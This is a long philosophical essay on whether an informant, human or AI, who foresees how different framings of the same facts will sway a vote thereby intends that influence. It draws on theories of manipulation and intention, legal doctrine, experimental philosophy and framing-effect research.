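# Whether foreseeing an audience's reaction makes every framing choice intentional influence

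## Why does foresight seem to remove the excuse of not having meant it?

There is usually more than one accurate way to present the same information. Each of these is a *framing*, and a *framing effect* is a difference in what people believe or choose that is due to the framing. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, a philosophical article, gives the stock example. Patients are predictably more likely to consent to an operation if a doctor tells them it has a 90% survival rate than if the doctor says it has a 10% mortality rate. Philosophers disagree about when this sort of influence is wrong, but many think it matters what the speaker was trying to do. On that view, a speaker who had no idea that the wording made a difference has a good excuse. It is much less clear what to think about a speaker who knew exactly what each wording would do.

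Suppose that an informant has to tell the public about a proposed rule. An informant is whoever has to report the facts to an audience, whether a person, an institution or an AI system. Without the rule, experts expect 1,000 accidents; the rule would prevent 900 of them. It passes if more than 50% of the public support it. The informant can predict how much support will follow from each way of reporting this, and its predictions are as follows. (The case and all its figures are fictional.)

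| What the informant says | Predicted support | Does the rule pass? |
|---|---|---|
| "Prevents 900" | 62% | Yes |
| Both figures, the good one first | 56% | Yes |
| Both figures, the bad one first | 53% | Yes |
| "Leaves 100" | 47% | No |
| Nothing | 49% | No |

"Prevents 900" and "leaves 100" are both true, and anyone who knows the total can subtract to get one from the other. Yet support for the rule differs by 15 points depending on which phrase people hear. At least 15 people in every 100 would therefore support the rule if they heard one phrase but not if they heard the other, and those people decide the vote. Giving both figures doesn't solve the informant's problem, because one has to come first and the order changes support by three points, although in this case the rule passes in either order.

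Silence is not a neutral baseline, because the informant's job is to report and because people who hear nothing lack the facts as well as the wording. "Prevents 900" produces 13 points more support than silence, but some of that presumably comes from people learning that the rule works well. Isolating the framing effect requires comparing accurate reports with each other, and its size then depends on the comparison. "Prevents 900" produces 15 points more support than "leaves 100", 9 more than both figures with the bad one first, and 6 more than both with the good one first. Every wording on the list changes support relative to at least one other.

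### Same words, different speakers

Three informants could all say that a rule "prevents 900" accidents. A campaigner wants the rule to pass and picks the wording that will get it through. A clerk has the same table of predictions as the campaigner but picks the wording because the office reports every rule by the number of accidents it prevents. A novice has never heard of framing effects and writes down the first accurate sentence that comes to mind.

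All three exert *influence*, which here means any change a speaker causes in what people believe, want or do, with no blame implied. For the campaigner and the clerk, 62% support is a *foreseen effect*, because they expect it from their choice, whether or not they want it. It is clearly an *intended effect*, one the speaker aims at as an end or as a means to an end, only for the campaigner, who wants the extra support as a means to passing the rule. A *side effect* is an effect of an act that is neither its end nor a means to it. The clerk's 62% looks like a foreseen side effect and the novice's like an unforeseen one. The campaigner's choice may have side effects too. If the campaigner knows that makers of safety equipment will profit from the rule but isn't aiming at that, their profits are a foreseen side effect.

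*Manipulation* is an objectionable kind of influence, and theories differ on what makes it objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of them by whether they stress bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. Independently of this sorting, theories also differ on whether a manipulator must have a particular aim. An *intention-based account* counts influence as manipulation only if the speaker had a certain aim.

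### How aims excuse

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an example that shows why such accounts are attractive. Graphic health warnings on cigarette packets work partly through fear and disgust, but people can see roughly why they are there, so the influence isn't hidden in any troubling sense. Suppose it came out that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, to move people from smoking to drinking. The pictures and their effect on smokers would be the same, but the public would rightly feel manipulated because of what the lobby had secretly been trying to do.

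Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making, and they add that the manipulator must intend it to be hidden. They reason that people already know that plenty of what influences them lies outside their awareness. Nobody feels like a puppet on learning that the weather affected a decision. But people don't expect deliberate meddling, and they shouldn't have to. The novice isn't meddling deliberately, because although the public may well not notice how the wording affects them, the novice doesn't notice either and so can't be trying to hide it.

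Jason Hanna, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines manipulation, or at least some types of it, as involving "the intentional use of nonrational means of influence" that make the target's deliberation worse. The novice uses the sentence "prevents 900" intentionally, but uses it to convey a number and has no idea that it is also a nonrational means of getting votes. Someone can use a thing intentionally without intending to use it as a means of influence, much as someone can lean on a wall without intending to lean on the light switch.

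Massimo Renzo, whom the encyclopedia also quotes, sets a stricter condition. On his account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons "in order to induce them to fall short". People fall short in this sense if they don't act as their reasons require, or if they do but the wrong reason moves them. Manipulation therefore requires a fairly specific purpose, which the novice doesn't come close to having.

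All three definitions excuse the novice, but for different reasons, so they don't protect the clerk equally. Renzo's "in order to" still protects the clerk, who isn't saying anything in order to make anybody reason badly. Hanna's wording protects the clerk less. The clerk intentionally uses a sentence knowing that it will work as a nonrational means for a good number of people, but it is hard to say whether that is the intentional use of a nonrational means. On the view of Susser and colleagues, the clerk knows that the influence is hidden from most of the audience but has done nothing to hide it. It could be argued either way whether leaving it hidden, when a sentence of explanation would reveal it, counts as intending that it be hidden. A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), describes online manipulation as working by "targeting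 and exploiting" people's vulnerabilities in making decisions. The novice can't exploit a weakness without knowing of it, whereas the clerk knows of it from a table that shows it to the percentage point.

"I didn't mean it" usually conveys both that the speaker didn't know what would happen and that they weren't trying to make it happen. Both are true of the novice, and ignorance may provide much of the excuse, though it is easy to credit only the lack of any aim. The clerk foresaw the reaction and can claim only that they weren't aiming for it. Foresight changes nothing in intention-based accounts, which officially rest on that claim anyway, but the excuse seems weaker without ignorance to support it.

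Nothing has changed for the audience either, who hear the same two words and are moved by the same amount, whoever is speaking. The essay *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* explores a similar oddity through scenarios about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be a false alarm. It seems that Petrov's free will shouldn't depend on how much someone else knows. That intuition is harder to hold when the other person knows the specific causes of Petrov's decision, and harder still when someone has influenced those causes to get a particular outcome. But the final scenario seems to add more than knowledge, because in it someone acts for the sake of the outcome. The clerk falls between the last two scenarios, knowing the causes and influencing them but, as far as anyone can tell, not for that purpose.

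### The argument from foresight

Here is the case against the clerk, in steps.

1. The informant knows what effect each framing will have on support.
2. It must choose one of the framings.
3. It could have chosen another, with a different effect.
4. So, in choosing the framing, it chose the effect. *(Open to dispute.)*
5. So the effect was intentional influence. *(Open to dispute.)*

The case of the accident rule assumes the first three steps, which can fail outside the example. Real informants may predict their audiences' reactions badly, and a clerk whose office has a binding rule about wording may have nothing to choose. But these complications don't affect the reasoning, and it isn't hard to imagine an informant who predicts well and is free to choose the wording.

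In step 4, "it chose the effect" can mean two things. It can mean that the informant chose an option knowing that it would have the effect. Someone who rents the cheaper of two flats, knowing that it is over a bar, has chosen the noise in this sense. Or it can mean that the informant chose the option *for* the effect, as someone who sleeps badly in silence might choose the flat because of the noise. Steps 1 to 3 establish only the weaker reading, but step 5 looks compelling on the stronger one. If the argument relies on the weaker reading to reach step 4 and the stronger one to reach step 5, it equivocates.

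A defender of the argument can reply that it doesn't need to equivocate, because anyone who chooses something with full knowledge of its effect brings about that effect intentionally. Philosophers disagree about this view of intention, so it needs its own argument, which steps 1 to 3 don't supply.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a formal definition of intent that Henry Ashton, one of its co-authors, modelled on criminal law. An AI system intends a result through an action if it has alternative actions, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that the action causes the result, and benefits from the result. In the numbered argument, steps 2 and 3 give the informant alternatives, and step 1 gives it foresight. It can observe the result by waiting for the vote. But no step establishes that the informant benefits. If the clerk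 gains nothing from the rule's passing, the clerk doesn't intend it on this definition, however exact the forecast.

The benefit condition may not quite fix the argument. Suppose the clerk lives on a dangerous road and would be safer under the rule, but writes "prevents 900" only because the office always does. All four conditions now hold, so the clerk would count as intending the result. That seems too quick, because the result could be a side effect that the clerk merely welcomes. The argument lacks a link between the effect and the informant's reason for choosing the words, and benefit is at best a rough stand-in for that link.

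### Intended, intentional, answerable

The argument is persuasive partly because it conflates three claims about the clerk: that they intended the extra support, that they brought it about intentionally, and that they are answerable for it.

A man mows his lawn at six on a Sunday morning, knowing that it will wake the neighbours. He doesn't intend to wake them, since waking them is neither his goal nor a way of getting the grass cut. People hesitate over whether he wakes them intentionally, though some will say he does because he doesn't do it by accident or unknowingly. But hardly anyone doubts that he is answerable for it. The neighbours are entitled to ask him why he did it, and it would be a poor reply to say that he wasn't trying to wake them.

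The clerk's position is similar. It seems right that the public could ask why the report said "prevents 900", given that the office knew the rule would fail under "leaves 100". But this doesn't show that the clerk intended the difference, because people can have to answer for things they didn't intend, as the man with the mower does. Likewise, showing that the clerk had no such intention would show that the clerk isn't a manipulator by, say, Renzo's definition, but not that the clerk did nothing wrong. Some theorists would call the clerk a manipulator anyway, because they require less than intention, such as recklessness or carelessness about how one's influence works.

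Even if the argument succeeds and the 62% was intentional influence, it wouldn't follow that it was manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the psychologist David Buss and colleagues use "manipulation" roughly as a synonym for "influence". In that sense the 62% would be manipulation, but calling it that would no longer be an accusation, since people influence each other intentionally whenever they give each other reasons. Nutrition labels are meant to affect what people buy, and Susser and colleagues don't count them as manipulative, because shoppers understand what the labels are for and deliberate better with them. They are warier of a message in which the state of Minnesota truthfully told its residents that 90% of them pay their taxes, hoping to persuade the other 10% to pay. They think this was plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed it, because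 its purpose may have been hidden. Both the labels and the tax message contain accurate information published partly for its effect, so even the campaigner, who wants votes and would admit it, isn't a manipulator on that ground alone. A critic still has to show something more, for instance that the influence was covert or that it left people reasoning worse about the rule than they otherwise would have.

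## Does foreseeing an effect make it intended?

The argument from foresight works only if foreseeing an effect means intending it. The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick proposed such a definition in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), where he wrote that "intention" should cover "all the consequences of an act that are foreseen as certain or probable". *What have I done?* (Chappell, 2013) quotes and rejects this definition. Under Sidgwick's definition, the clerk intends the 62% just as much as the campaigner does, and the argument succeeds.

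Sidgwick's reason was that people can't escape responsibility for a foreseen consequence by pleading that they didn't want it. That is plausible, but it is a point about responsibility, and the man with the mower was responsible for waking his neighbours even though he didn't intend to wake them. Sidgwick doesn't seem to have thought he was reporting a discovery about the mind, since in another passage, quoted in Gould's *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, he recommended the wide usage as "most convenient". Someone can accept his view of responsibility and still want a narrower word for what the campaigner is doing and the clerk isn't.

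Jeremy Bentham named this distinction in 1789, in definitions that Duff quotes in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*. A consequence is directly intentional if the prospect of producing it was a link in the chain of causes that led the person to act. It is obliquely intentional if the person had it in view and thought it likely, but the prospect was not such a link. The campaigner's 62% is directly intentional and the clerk's only obliquely so. On Bentham's terms, the argument can therefore call both effects intentional, but the clerk can still reply that one of them was only obliquely so. Whether that is a good defence is a moral question. Duff reads Bentham as calling both kinds intentional because he saw no crucial moral difference between them.

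The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm gives a subtler argument for the same conclusion. Suppose a hunter fires at a stag, intending to kill it and knowing that the shot will also kill the king. Chisholm held that the hunter intends the combined outcome, that the stag and the king die, but not the king's death by itself. By the same reasoning, the clerk would intend the combined outcome of reporting the rule and raising support for it. Duff objects that "and" wrongly implies that the hunter is acting partly to kill the king, and would say instead that the hunter intends to kill the stag despite the fact that this will kill the king. This seems a better description of someone who regrets a side effect, but "despite" is an odd word for a clerk who has no view about the vote.

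Foresight also looks like intention to philosophers who think that an intention is a kind of belief. *Intended and Foreseen Unavoidable Consequences* (2018) describes a version of this view in which intending to bake a loaf is believing that one will bring about a loaf by this very belief. Critics object that someone who confidently expects a side effect also has a belief about what they will bring about. But the words "by this very belief" may keep the clerk from counting as intending to win votes. The campaigner writes "prevents 900" because of a belief that it will win votes, whereas the clerk would have written it without any belief about votes.

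### Asking why

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe held that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, when it asks for the person's reason for acting. "For no particular reason" is an acceptable answer, but someone who replies "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question. As Gould explains, she also thought that one physical act can be intentional under one description and not under another. A novice who is asked "Why are you raising support for the rule?" will reject the question, not having known about that effect. The clerk foresaw it and so can't reject the question on that ground.

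It doesn't follow that the clerk raises support intentionally. Anscombe describes a man who pumps water into a house, knowing it is poisoned. Like the clerk, he is doing his usual job, and he doesn't care what is in the water. By Anscombe's criteria, he intentionally refills the house's supply but doesn't intentionally refill it with poisoned water, because the poison has no place in his reasons.

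When her question is asked about framing, an answer can explain the report without explaining its wording. If someone asks an informant "Why did you write that sentence?", it is natural to reply "To inform the public." But "leaves 100" would also have informed the public, so this reply doesn't explain why the informant wrote "prevents 900" instead. The campaigner can explain the choice by mentioning votes, and the clerk by mentioning the office's practice. An informant who has no such practice to cite, and who keeps repeating that the aim was to inform, still hasn't given a reason for the wording. There may not have been one, since people do sometimes just pick. Still, the aim of informing can't by itself show that the predicted effect played no part in the choice.

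### Two bombers

In a 1987 book, the philosopher Michael Bratman gave the standard illustration of the difference between intending an effect and foreseeing it. Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* quotes it at length. Two pilots both want to help win a war. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to kill the children inside and terrorize the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children. Strategic Bomber has worried a lot about this and concluded that the military gain outweighs it. Both pilots are sure that children will die, but Bratman thinks that only Terror Bomber intends their deaths.

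He supports this by describing three roles that intentions play. First, an intention poses problems about means. Terror Bomber has to work out what time of day to attack and which bombs to use in order to kill the children, while Strategic Bomber has no such problem to solve. Second, an intention rules out conflicting plans. If a troop movement would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, Terror Bomber has a reason not to order it, but Strategic Bomber doesn't. Third, people adjust what they do to achieve what they intend. If Terror Bomber learns in mid-air that the children have moved to another school, he will try to follow them, while Strategic Bomber will carry on to the plant.

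Each mark has a counterpart in the case of the accident rule:

| Mark of an intention | Campaigner | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Poses problems about means | Looks for a wording that would do better than 62%, and for the best day to publish it | Looks up how the office reports rules |
| Rules out conflicting plans | Can't agree to send every household a leaflet that would cancel the framing effect | Can approve the leaflet without giving up anything planned |
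| Leads to adjustments | Switches if a new forecast favours "leaves 100" | Keeps "prevents 900" whatever the new forecast |

So the marks distinguish the campaigner from the clerk, even though both wrote the same words with the same forecast of the audience's reaction. The forecast makes the campaigner's job much easier, but having it doesn't mean the clerk shares the campaigner's aim.

The marks of intention are easier to see in a bombing campaign than in a single sentence. A pilot has hours in which to follow the children or not. An informant may read a table, write two words and go home, and a campaigner whose table already contains the best wording doesn't need to work out any further means. Then the marks describe what the informant was disposed to do if things had gone differently, which perhaps nobody will ever see. That makes the intention hard to detect, but the campaigner still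 differs from the clerk.

### Doing something intentionally without intending it

So far, Bratman's view supports the clerk. But he also thinks that a person can bring something about intentionally without intending it. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he gives an example in which he intends to run a marathon and believes that he will wear down his sneakers by doing so, but doesn't intend to wear them down. He doesn't look for ways to do it or let the state of the soles guide how he runs. Even so, he may well wear them down intentionally. He thinks this is clearest if he consciously notes the wear as he runs and if it has some independent significance for him, perhaps because the sneakers are a family heirloom.

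Bratman thinks a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it, because the two notions have different uses. We say what people intend to explain and predict what they will think and do next, whereas we say what they did intentionally partly to settle what they are responsible for. If we said that the runner intends to ruin his sneakers, we would explain his behavior badly, since he won't act like someone who has that intention.

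The conclusion of the numbered argument may therefore be true but establish less than it seemed to. Even if the clerk raised support for the rule intentionally, it doesn't follow that the clerk intended to raise it. A theorist like Renzo, who requires that the speaker act in order to make people fall short, therefore has no reason to change the verdict. Hanna's definition, which uses the word "intentional", may still apply to the clerk if foreseeing an effect is enough to make it intentional.

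Foresight may not be enough. Bratman left open whether bringing about a side effect intentionally also requires not being indifferent to it, and a clerk who has no interest in the vote is clearly indifferent. On Duff's view, which doesn't depend on the clerk's feelings, people bring about a foreseen side effect intentionally only if it counted as a reason against what they did. If Duff crosses a snowy lawn knowing that he will mark the snow, it would normally be wrong to say that he marks it intentionally, because there is no reason not to mark it and so nothing for him to explain. If someone wanted the snow left smooth, he would be marking it intentionally.

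People can disagree about what counts as such a reason. Duff imagines an examiner who fails a bad thesis knowing that this will end the student's career. A critic may say that the examiner ruins the career intentionally, though perhaps justifiably. The examiner may reply that an examiner's job is to judge the thesis, so the student's career isn't even a weak reason to pass it. A clerk could say something similar about the vote. Whether or not this reply is convincing, it creates a problem for the argument from foresight. If Duff is right, we have to decide whether the clerk should have paid attention to the effect on the vote before we can say that the clerk brought it about intentionally. A critic then can't use the fact that it was intentional to show that the clerk should have paid attention.

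### Why isn't the whole package intended?

The clerk is an easy case because the clerk barely deliberates. A harder case is an informant with no house style who reads all five predictions, dislikes the thought of swinging a vote, and still chooses "prevents 900" because it is short. This informant thought about the effect and went ahead, so it is hard to see how the effect could be unintended.

Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, turns this worry into a puzzle. Each of the following claims is plausible, but they can't all be true:

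1. A fully rational person can foresee an important side effect of an action and not intend it.
2. If a rational person considers an important side effect while deliberating, their decision to act will include a decision to bring it about.
3. People intend to do whatever they decide to do.

Some philosophers reject the second claim, saying it is enough to *believe* that the side effect will happen. Rozeboom disagrees, because deliberation is supposed to leave us settled about what to do. He describes a father who can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. The father chooses the interview, but is so uncomfortable with the choice that he treats leaving the child at school as a prediction rather than part of his decision. He is still unsettled, because he hasn't become willing to accept that consequence. An informant who picks a wording and then remarks that the forecast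 happens to be 62% sounds rather like this father. If Rozeboom is right, an informant who has properly made up their mind has decided on the swing in the vote as well as the words. That would establish most of what the argument from foresight needs from step 4.

But Rozeboom rejects the third claim, so deciding on the swing doesn't amount to intending it. To deliberate about an option, we have to think of it as serving some end. Rozeboom's example is a woman deciding whether to ask for the Fourth of July off to watch her son march in a parade. She notices that asking would also distract her supervisor from her colleagues' poor work, and she would like that, but it isn't the purpose of the request. While she deliberates, she conditionally intends to ask for the day off in order to see the parade, provided that she decides to ask. Once she decides, she simply intends to ask in order to see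 the parade. She has decided on distracting the supervisor without intending it, because the conditional intention that her intention came from was never about the supervisor.

The informant can be described in the same way. Before deciding, they intend to write "prevents 900" in order to report briefly, if they choose that wording. Once they choose it, the intention is no longer conditional, but its purpose is still to report briefly. The swing in the vote is part of their decision but not part of their intention, and this would be true even if they had welcomed it.

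Rozeboom argues that side effects stay out of the conditional intention because including them would waste effort. Someone who intends a side effect has to keep track of the means to it, which takes more effort than just believing it will happen. For present purposes, this is the weakest part of the account. Keeping track of the means to a framing effect takes very little effort when someone has written them all down in a table, and it might take an AI system almost none. If saving effort were the only reason to leave side effects out of our intentions, an informant that was better at prediction would have less reason to leave them out.

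A better reason seems to be that someone who intends an effect is committed to finding another way of producing it if the first way fails. The informant who dislikes swinging votes has no reason to take on that commitment, however little effort it would take. Bratman makes the related suggestion that personal policies can keep side effects out of our intentions, as an office's policy of never campaigning might do. Rozeboom replies that this helps only people who have such policies, whereas the first claim is supposed to hold for rational people in general. This is a fair objection to Bratman's suggestion as a general theory, but it is less of a problem for a public office, which could adopt such a policy.

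The harder case is an informant who finds two wordings equally short and clear, and chooses the one they expect to bring more support. Like the woman who asked her supervisor for the day off, they might say the support was only a happy side effect. But she would have asked anyway, whereas this informant had no other reason to prefer one wording, so it is difficult to see what purpose the choice had other than getting support.

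### Effects too close to separate

If people intend only the effects they aim at, they can make some terrible excuses. Duff imagines someone who decapitates Pat to test a new guillotine and says that Pat's death was a mere side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of *closeness*. Some effects are so close to what a person means to do that nobody can sincerely intend one without the other, but it is hard to say how close an effect must be for this to hold.

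Bratman's three marks don't solve the problem. Di Nucci tries them on a well-known case in which a bystander pushes a fat man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. The bystander has to work out whether the man is heavy enough to stop the trolley, but not how to make sure he dies, and won't push him if the trolley stops by itself. By Bratman's marks, the bystander intends to stop the trolley and merely foresees the death, which is hard to accept. The clerk's critics could fairly ask whether "I only meant to report the rule" is the same kind of excuse.

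Some changes in a listener's belief are so close to the act of telling that the speaker cannot sensibly deny intending them. Telling people that the rule prevents 900 accidents is, among other things, trying to get them to believe that it does. It would be nearly as strange to write "prevents 900" and deny emphasizing the prevented accidents, because the phrase itself states their number and leaves the reader to work out the remaining 100.

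Support for the rule is less closely connected to the phrase. One test Duff considers is whether the first thing could possibly happen without the second. A person can hear "prevents 900", subtract, and still oppose the rule, and the forecast is that 38 of every 100 people who hear the phrase will not support it. It may still be practically certain that public support overall will be higher than under "leaves 100", but that alone would not make the extra support intended. It is also practically certain that a bottle of whisky will give Duff a hangover, and he doesn't drink it intending to get one.

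Duff isn't satisfied with this test. He thinks that someone who blows up an airliner for the insurance on its cargo intends to kill the passengers, even though the link between the explosion and the deaths seems to be causal, not logical. He also thinks that we sometimes have to decide how close two things are by deciding what a person may be asked to answer for. One of his examples is a man called Steane, who broadcast for the Germans during the Second World War after they had threatened him and his family. An English court convicted him of acting with intent to assist the enemy, but the appeal court overturned the conviction because he might have intended only to save his family. Duff argues that the answer depends on what "assist" means. If it means making the enemy's success more likely, Steane could say that this was a separate effect of his broadcasts. But if it means doing what the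 enemy tells you to do for its benefit, then broadcasting for the enemy *is* assisting it, and he couldn't intend one without the other.

The same could be true of "campaigning". Suppose the rule's supporters already had "Prevents 900!" on their posters. An office that printed the phrase on its official notice would have trouble insisting that it was merely reporting, because repeating one side's slogan is more or less campaigning. In the original case the phrase has no such history, so using it is much easier to distinguish from campaigning.

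Chappell thinks attempts to measure closeness are hopeless. Suppose we bury a time capsule that nobody is to open until 2350. We intentionally dig a hole, and we intentionally tell the people of 2350 about our lives. We also knowingly but not intentionally provide some possible loot for thieves in the twenty-second century, although this effect falls between the other two on most measures of distance. Foreseeing an effect doesn't make it intended either. Chappell went for a bike ride knowing for certain that it would slightly alter the regional health service's exercise statistics, but didn't intend to alter them. Nor does an effect have to be probable to be intended. Chappell was trying to beat a personal best on a day when success was unlikely, and would have beaten it intentionally.

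According to Chappell, our shared understanding of what counts as doing a given thing settles whether a foreseen effect is intended. Anyone who knows what a bike ride is can see that the cyclist is out to exercise, not to adjust the statistics. Private declarations don't help much either way. A campaigner who murmurs "I am only informing people" while changing the wording after every new forecast is campaigning, and competent observers will say so. Chappell also disagrees with Bratman, holding that once someone has completed an action, what they intended and what they did intentionally are the same.

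This approach gives a sensible verdict on the clerk, because everyone recognizes what the clerk is doing as filling in a report. It is less helpful with the informant who has no house style and a full table of forecasts. We learned to tell informing from campaigning by watching speakers who had only a rough idea of what their words would do, and we may have no settled way to describe someone who can predict those effects to the percentage point. Chappell accepts that our conventions are incomplete and suggests that there may therefore be no definite fact about what the person intended.

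### Does certainty matter?

Criminal lawyers have had to be more definite. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father had killed his baby son by throwing him onto a hard surface, but the prosecution didn't claim that he wanted the child to die. The House of Lords held that a jury in such a case may not find the intention required for murder unless death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring unforeseen intervention, and the defendant realized that it was. The trial judge had told the jury that a "substantial risk" was enough, so the Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter.

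In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated the ruling as a rule of evidence, so a jury may infer intention from foresight of a virtual certainty but doesn't have to. Such foresight is therefore not quite the same as intention. This fits the campaigner and the clerk fairly well. If a speaker knew what effect "prevents 900" would have, that is some evidence that they wrote it to have that effect, while a well-documented house style is evidence that they didn't.

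The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislation, distinguishes the two states of mind. People act *purposely* with respect to a result if it is their conscious object to cause it, and *knowingly* if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. Either is enough for murder, but conspiracy and complicity require the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. The drafters could therefore hold people liable for what they knowingly cause without claiming that they aimed at it. In the Code's terms, the campaigner raises support purposely, and the clerk does so knowingly if the forecast is good enough.

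So certainty doesn't turn a side effect into an aim, though it may well affect how much someone has to answer for, and it can be good evidence of what they intended. Suppose that it did, and that the forecasts in the case of the accident rule can be wrong by four points either way. An informant who writes "prevents 900" can be sure that the rule will pass, because even 58% is enough. One who gives both figures with the bad one first can't be sure, because 53% could turn out to be 49%. A clerk who used the first wording without caring whether the rule passed would then intend it to pass, while a campaigner who used the second in the hope of scraping through would not, which is surely the wrong way round.

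### What people call intentional

Perhaps philosophers and lawyers both make finer distinctions than ordinary speakers do. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, put the question to 78 people in a Manhattan park. Each read one of two stories. In the first, a vice-president tells a company's chairman that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and wants only to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The second story is almost identical, except that the vice-president says the programme will help the environment, and it does.

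Of those who read about harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about help, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. The chairman's foresight and indifference are the same in both stories. In a second experiment, 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends soldiers either into or out of the line of fire. The harm was called intentional by 77% of those who read about it, and the benefit by 30%. On a scale from 0 to 6, blame for the harms averaged 4.8 and praise for the benefits averaged 1.4.

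These were small samples from one park, but *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the early research, lists replications with other stories, in other cultures and among different age groups. Researchers agree less about why the effect occurs. Knobe suggested that moral judgement helps determine how people apply the concept of intentional action. The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman thought the explanation had more to do with conversation. In their view, people say "intentionally" to blame the chairman, because "not intentionally" would sound like excusing him.

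Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, explored a different possibility with pairs of stories, some of which have nothing to do with morality. In one pair, a man buys a large drink, not caring that it costs a dollar more in one story or comes in a special cup in the other. People are readier to say that he intentionally paid the extra dollar than that he intentionally got the cup. Machery's explanation is that we think people intentionally incur the drawbacks they accept for the sake of a benefit. If that is right, people may be readier to say that an informant swung the vote intentionally if the informant had scruples about it and reluctantly accepted it as a drawback than if the informant regarded it as a bonus.

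None of the explanations gives much support to calling an effect intentional just because someone foresaw it. The chairman foresaw the side effect in both of Knobe's stories, but most people called it intentional in only one. Knobe's chairman stories also didn't include a neutral side effect, and many framing effects are neutral. If a wording makes readers more likely to remember a number than a percentage, probably few people would say the writer did this intentionally, however well the writer predicted it.

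The extra support for the accident rule is different, because people disagree about whether it is good or bad. If the pattern carries over, people who oppose the rule will tend to say that the clerk intentionally swung the vote, and people who favour it will tend to say that the clerk just wrote a report, even if they agree about everything the clerk knew, did and wanted. Some supporters of the rule might also call the influence intentional, because they think it is bad for votes to depend on wording, whichever side gains. But they would be calling it intentional partly because they already thought it was bad, so they couldn't then use the intention to show what was bad about it.

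## How strong are framing effects, and how well can they be predicted?

The argument from foresight starts with an informant who knows what effect each framing will have. This is possible only if framing effects are large and regular enough to forecast and someone can forecast them. Psychologists have measured these effects for more than forty years and have a fairly good idea of their size. Forecasting them with language models is much newer, and results so far are mixed.

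### From the disease problem to the news

The best-known experiment is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people for certain, while programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under A, 400 people would die, and under B there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose A, 50 percentage points fewer. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

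In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) tested framing on something closer to a real medical decision. They asked 238 patients, 424 physicians and 491 graduate students to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery gave a better chance of being alive after five years, but 10 in 100 patients died during or soon after it, while none died during radiation. Some participants saw these figures as survival rates and others as death rates. Overall, 18% chose radiation when they read about survival and 44% when they read about deaths. Expertise didn't help much, since the corresponding figures for physicians were 16% and 50%.

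Later researchers have confirmed that the effect is real but usually find it smaller. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the disease problem with 36 samples and more than 6,000 people. They found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 in the original, which is very roughly a gap of 25 to 30 percentage points instead of 50. Alexander Steiger and Anton Kühberger (2018) reanalysed a large collection of earlier experiments, correcting for journals' tendency to publish only positive results, and estimated the effect at 0.52 standard deviations. They also found that its size varied a good deal with the design of the experiment, so an informant has no single figure to look up.

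Political news seems to move people less. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses experiments by Hopkins and Mummolo as its human benchmark. They framed news about crime, terrorism, health care and economic stimulus, and the frames shifted opinion on the topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, that would be five percentage points. News frames often bring up a new consideration instead of restating a figure, so the comparison with "prevents 900" and "leaves 100" is loose. Still, the fictional 15-point shift in the accident rule case would be about 0.30 standard deviations, between the effects of a typical news frame and the disease problem, so it is somewhat high for politics but not absurd.

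These are averages, and some people are more affected by framing than others. Ellen Peters and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and Decision Making*, found that people who were worse with numbers were more affected by whether an exam result appeared as the percentage right or the percentage wrong. But most framing experiments show each person only one version, so researchers can't tell who would have answered differently after reading the other. Making decisions in groups doesn't seem to reduce framing effects. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, describe experiments by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues in which people tackled the disease problem and two other tasks alone, in groups of equals, or as advisers to a leader. Neither kind of group showed significantly less bias than individuals.

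### Bias or information?

Tversky and Kahneman explain the disease problem by the way people value gains and losses. People judge an outcome against a reference point, which the wording can change. If the description counts lives saved, people compare the outcome with everyone dying, so every survivor is a gain. If it counts deaths, they compare the outcome with everyone living. Each additional life saved or lost makes less difference to them than the one before.

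A simple calculation shows how this could reverse a choice. Suppose that the value of saving some number of lives is the square root of that number. Saving 200 for certain is then worth about 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth only about 8.2, so the certain option wins. Now count deaths, and let the badness of a loss be the square root of the number who die. A certain loss of 400 has a badness of 20, while a two-in-three chance of losing 600 has a badness of about 16.3, so the gamble wins. (The full theory also makes losses loom larger than gains and adjusts the probabilities, but the reversal doesn't depend on that.)

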